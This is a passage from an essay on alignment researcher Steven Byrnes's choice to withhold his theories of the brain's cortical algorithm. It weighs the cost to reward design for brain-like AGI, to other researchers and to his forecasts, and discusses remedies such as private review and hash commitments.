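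Some readers don't need the missing parts. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* reacted with alarm and wrote that Byrnes was "just obviously correct". Asked which argument had persuaded them, the commenter mentioned that an AGI doesn't have to be a language model, and that the human brain shows how much less data another kind might need. Anyone can make that argument in public. Byrnes's silence probably hurts him more with people like Greenblatt and Cannell, who already know the public arguments, disagree about the details, and are best able to tell him if he is wrong.

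### Designing rewards for an unknown learner

Byrnes wants other researchers to design reward functions for brain-like AGI, but he won't tell them in detail how he thinks it will learn. He can reply that they only need to know the general type of system, which is actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, where a part called the critic predicts how well things will turn out.

We can test this reply on a design question. Suppose developers want a machine to care whether the people around it are well. They can't write "well" as a line of code, because the machine forms that concept during training. They have to find a way to attach a reward to the concept.

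One approach is to wait until the machine has the concept of somebody being well, then find the pattern of activity that appears when it thinks about this. The developers reward the machine whenever that pattern appears. The critic learns to expect a reward from these thoughts, and the machine starts to prefer plans that it expects to leave people well. If the machine's activity can be read, a designer can work all of this out from Byrnes's general description, without knowing what the neurons in layer 2 compute.

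The trouble starts when the machine keeps learning. It may come to distinguish healthy people from merely contented ones, or think of a case its makers never considered, such as a person who is permanently sedated and perfectly happy. The reward might stay with the old pattern, move to one of the new concepts or spread to both. The outcome depends on how learning changes a concept the machine already has, and Byrnes's general description doesn't determine that.

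One of his two general plans for safe AGI is to plant a desire in roughly this way, and one of his main worries about the plan is that it seems to clash with continuous learning. At the end of 2025 he was still quite confused about this problem, even though he knows everything he is withholding. His private ideas may be too incomplete to settle the question, or they may have little to do with it. In either case, other researchers would probably gain less from reading them than the example suggests.

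His other plan is to give the machine something like human social instincts. His biggest worry about this plan is that these instincts may produce good behavior only in a creature that lives at human speed, among others of similar power. Researchers can study that question without any theory of the cortex.

A reader of Byrnes's 2020 overview suspected that some features of the cortical algorithm itself keep people from pursuing a goal as ruthlessly as a pure optimizer would. If so, part of what makes people safe is in the algorithm, which Byrnes withholds. He replied that he was open to changing more than the drives, for example by restricting what information enters the system or controlling how it flows between areas. But he knew of no big change to the cortical algorithm that would leave it working as well as before. Nobody else can check this answer without a description of the algorithm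 he had in mind.

### Research left undone

Byrnes said in 2020 that he didn't much care to pursue his cortical ideas, so he may never find out whether they are right. Further study has changed his mind before, for example about the amygdala. He might also have made quick progress, since he finds neuroscience much easier than alignment. Neuroscience already has a great deal of experimental evidence, and the questions that puzzle him are small gaps among things he thinks he understands.

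An untested belief about the cortex can also influence what a researcher works on. In 2025 Byrnes meant to write about a world with many competing AGIs, but he ended up with a lot of notes and confusion. Meanwhile, he had become more confident that a single superintelligence would dominate, which would make the subject pointless, so he gave it up. He expects a single superintelligence to dominate partly because he thinks the cortical algorithm is simple and takes little compute to run. If he is wrong about the algorithm, he may have dropped a subject that matters.

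This is probably one of the smaller losses, though. In *My computational framework for the brain*, Byrnes called the question of how the inborn parts of the brain steer the cortex "The Most Important And Time-Sensitive Problem In All Of Neuroscience", and he hadn't seen anyone in the literature treat it as a problem. Time he doesn't spend on the cortex can go to this question, which hardly anyone else is asking.

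### Isolation or leakage

TsviBT's essay on brain emulation describes a more general dilemma, based on the history of AI safety research. TsviBT argues that nobody can work out how to make an AGI safe without learning new things about how AGI works. If researchers share what they learn, developers will use it to build more powerful AI. If they don't share it, they have to work alone or in small groups, and the problem is too hard for that. TsviBT thinks both approaches have failed so far, and that sharing also sped up AI.

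The failures are weak evidence that isolation is to blame. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's largely private research program failed, but so did the researchers who could talk to the whole field. The problem may have been too hard for everyone. Byrnes is also less isolated than TsviBT assumes, because he cuts himself off only on the subject of the cortex. Herd, Marblestone and several others regularly read his work on social drives.

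In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes describes a similar dilemma for the period after somebody discovers a new and more powerful kind of AI. If word gets out about how it works, he expects progress to become so fast that nobody will have time to use early versions for safety work. But secrecy would prevent public evaluation of the risks, leave most alignment researchers unable to help, and keep society from making much use of the new AI to strengthen its defenses. He can picture a deliberate slowdown only if one group is far ahead of the rest, maintains excellent secrecy, and uses up its lead on careful testing. He thinks this would gain months at best.

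He concludes that researchers have to prepare while the new kind of AI still looks irrelevant. But his own silence already puts them in a milder version of the second situation, since he is urging them to prepare for a machine he won't fully describe. He can fairly answer that a lack of information isn't holding them back at present, because he has published a 200-page introduction to the subject and very few people work on it. If dozens of researchers got stuck on questions about how the machine learns, his silence would do much more harm to their work than it does today.

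### Possible remedies

Nobody is known to have taken up Byrnes's 2020 offer to submit his riskier posts to a review board. The two people who read one of his drafts for safety had no objection, so we can't tell how he would have responded if they had objected. Reviewers who are asked only whether a post is safe to publish may also judge an idea too dangerous without noticing that it is false.

A writer could use an AI model to check an unpublished idea for errors without showing it to anyone else. By the end of 2025, Byrnes was showing almost all his finished drafts to language models before he published them. He found most of their advice bad but some of it useful, and he didn't use them to think through new research. Models have improved a great deal since then. An idea he typed into a company's chatbot would end up on an AI developer's computers, but a model running on his own machine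 would avoid that. It could catch a contradiction or find a published experiment that rules an idea out, but it couldn't settle a question that requires a new experiment.

Herd found the critical mistake in Byrnes's work on social drives while it was still a draft, so Byrnes got the most valuable correction he mentions without publishing anything. Private review could also work for ideas about the cortex. Herd, who has withheld a theory of his own, is an obvious person to ask. Whether he and Byrnes have compared their private ideas isn't public. Byrnes dislikes burdening people with secrets, but this objection is weaker for someone who already keeps some.

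Members of a small circle may share the same assumptions, and the person who could spot an error may be outside it. For example, the German army's restricted report on boron in graphite apparently never reached Walther Bothe.

Since about 2004, Herd has been increasingly reluctant to publish his full theories, for fear that others would use them to speed up AI. In 2026 he outlined one of them in public, after deciding that language models had made it harmless. Readers can now criticize the theory, but he says it now has little to do with the AI he expects.

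In 2020, Byrnes suggested that researchers could try to speed up the reverse-engineering of the cortex if they had a really solid plan for building safe brain-like AGI. Under this condition for release, safety researchers would get the details only after making the plan, though they might have needed the details to make it.

An author who withholds an idea can still prove later that he had it early by publishing a hash of it now. Someone suggested this to a pseudonymous commenter who claimed to find AI progress easy to predict but wouldn't share enough detail for anyone to believe it. It would work for a theory of the cortex as well. Charles Hoskinson's hash gave away the title of a secret paper because the title was short enough to guess, but an author can prevent that by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it. A hash would establish when Byrnes had an idea but not whether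 it was good, and nobody could use it to check his forecasts until he revealed the text.

Byrnes most often publishes his conclusions without the mechanism behind them. In his graphics-card forecast, he tells policymakers what he expects without telling builders how to achieve it. The forecast has alarmed some readers and left others unconvinced. It has also drawn objections about memory and chip design that he can answer without revealing anything about the cortex.

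He could make such forecasts easier to judge by separating what he believes on public evidence from what he believes because of his private ideas. He did something close to this in 2023, when he admitted that he was giving the hundredfold saving without justification. If he had added that his 75 percent would fall to 40 percent (an invented figure) without the ideas he was withholding, readers who didn't trust them could have used the lower number, and a builder would have learned very little.
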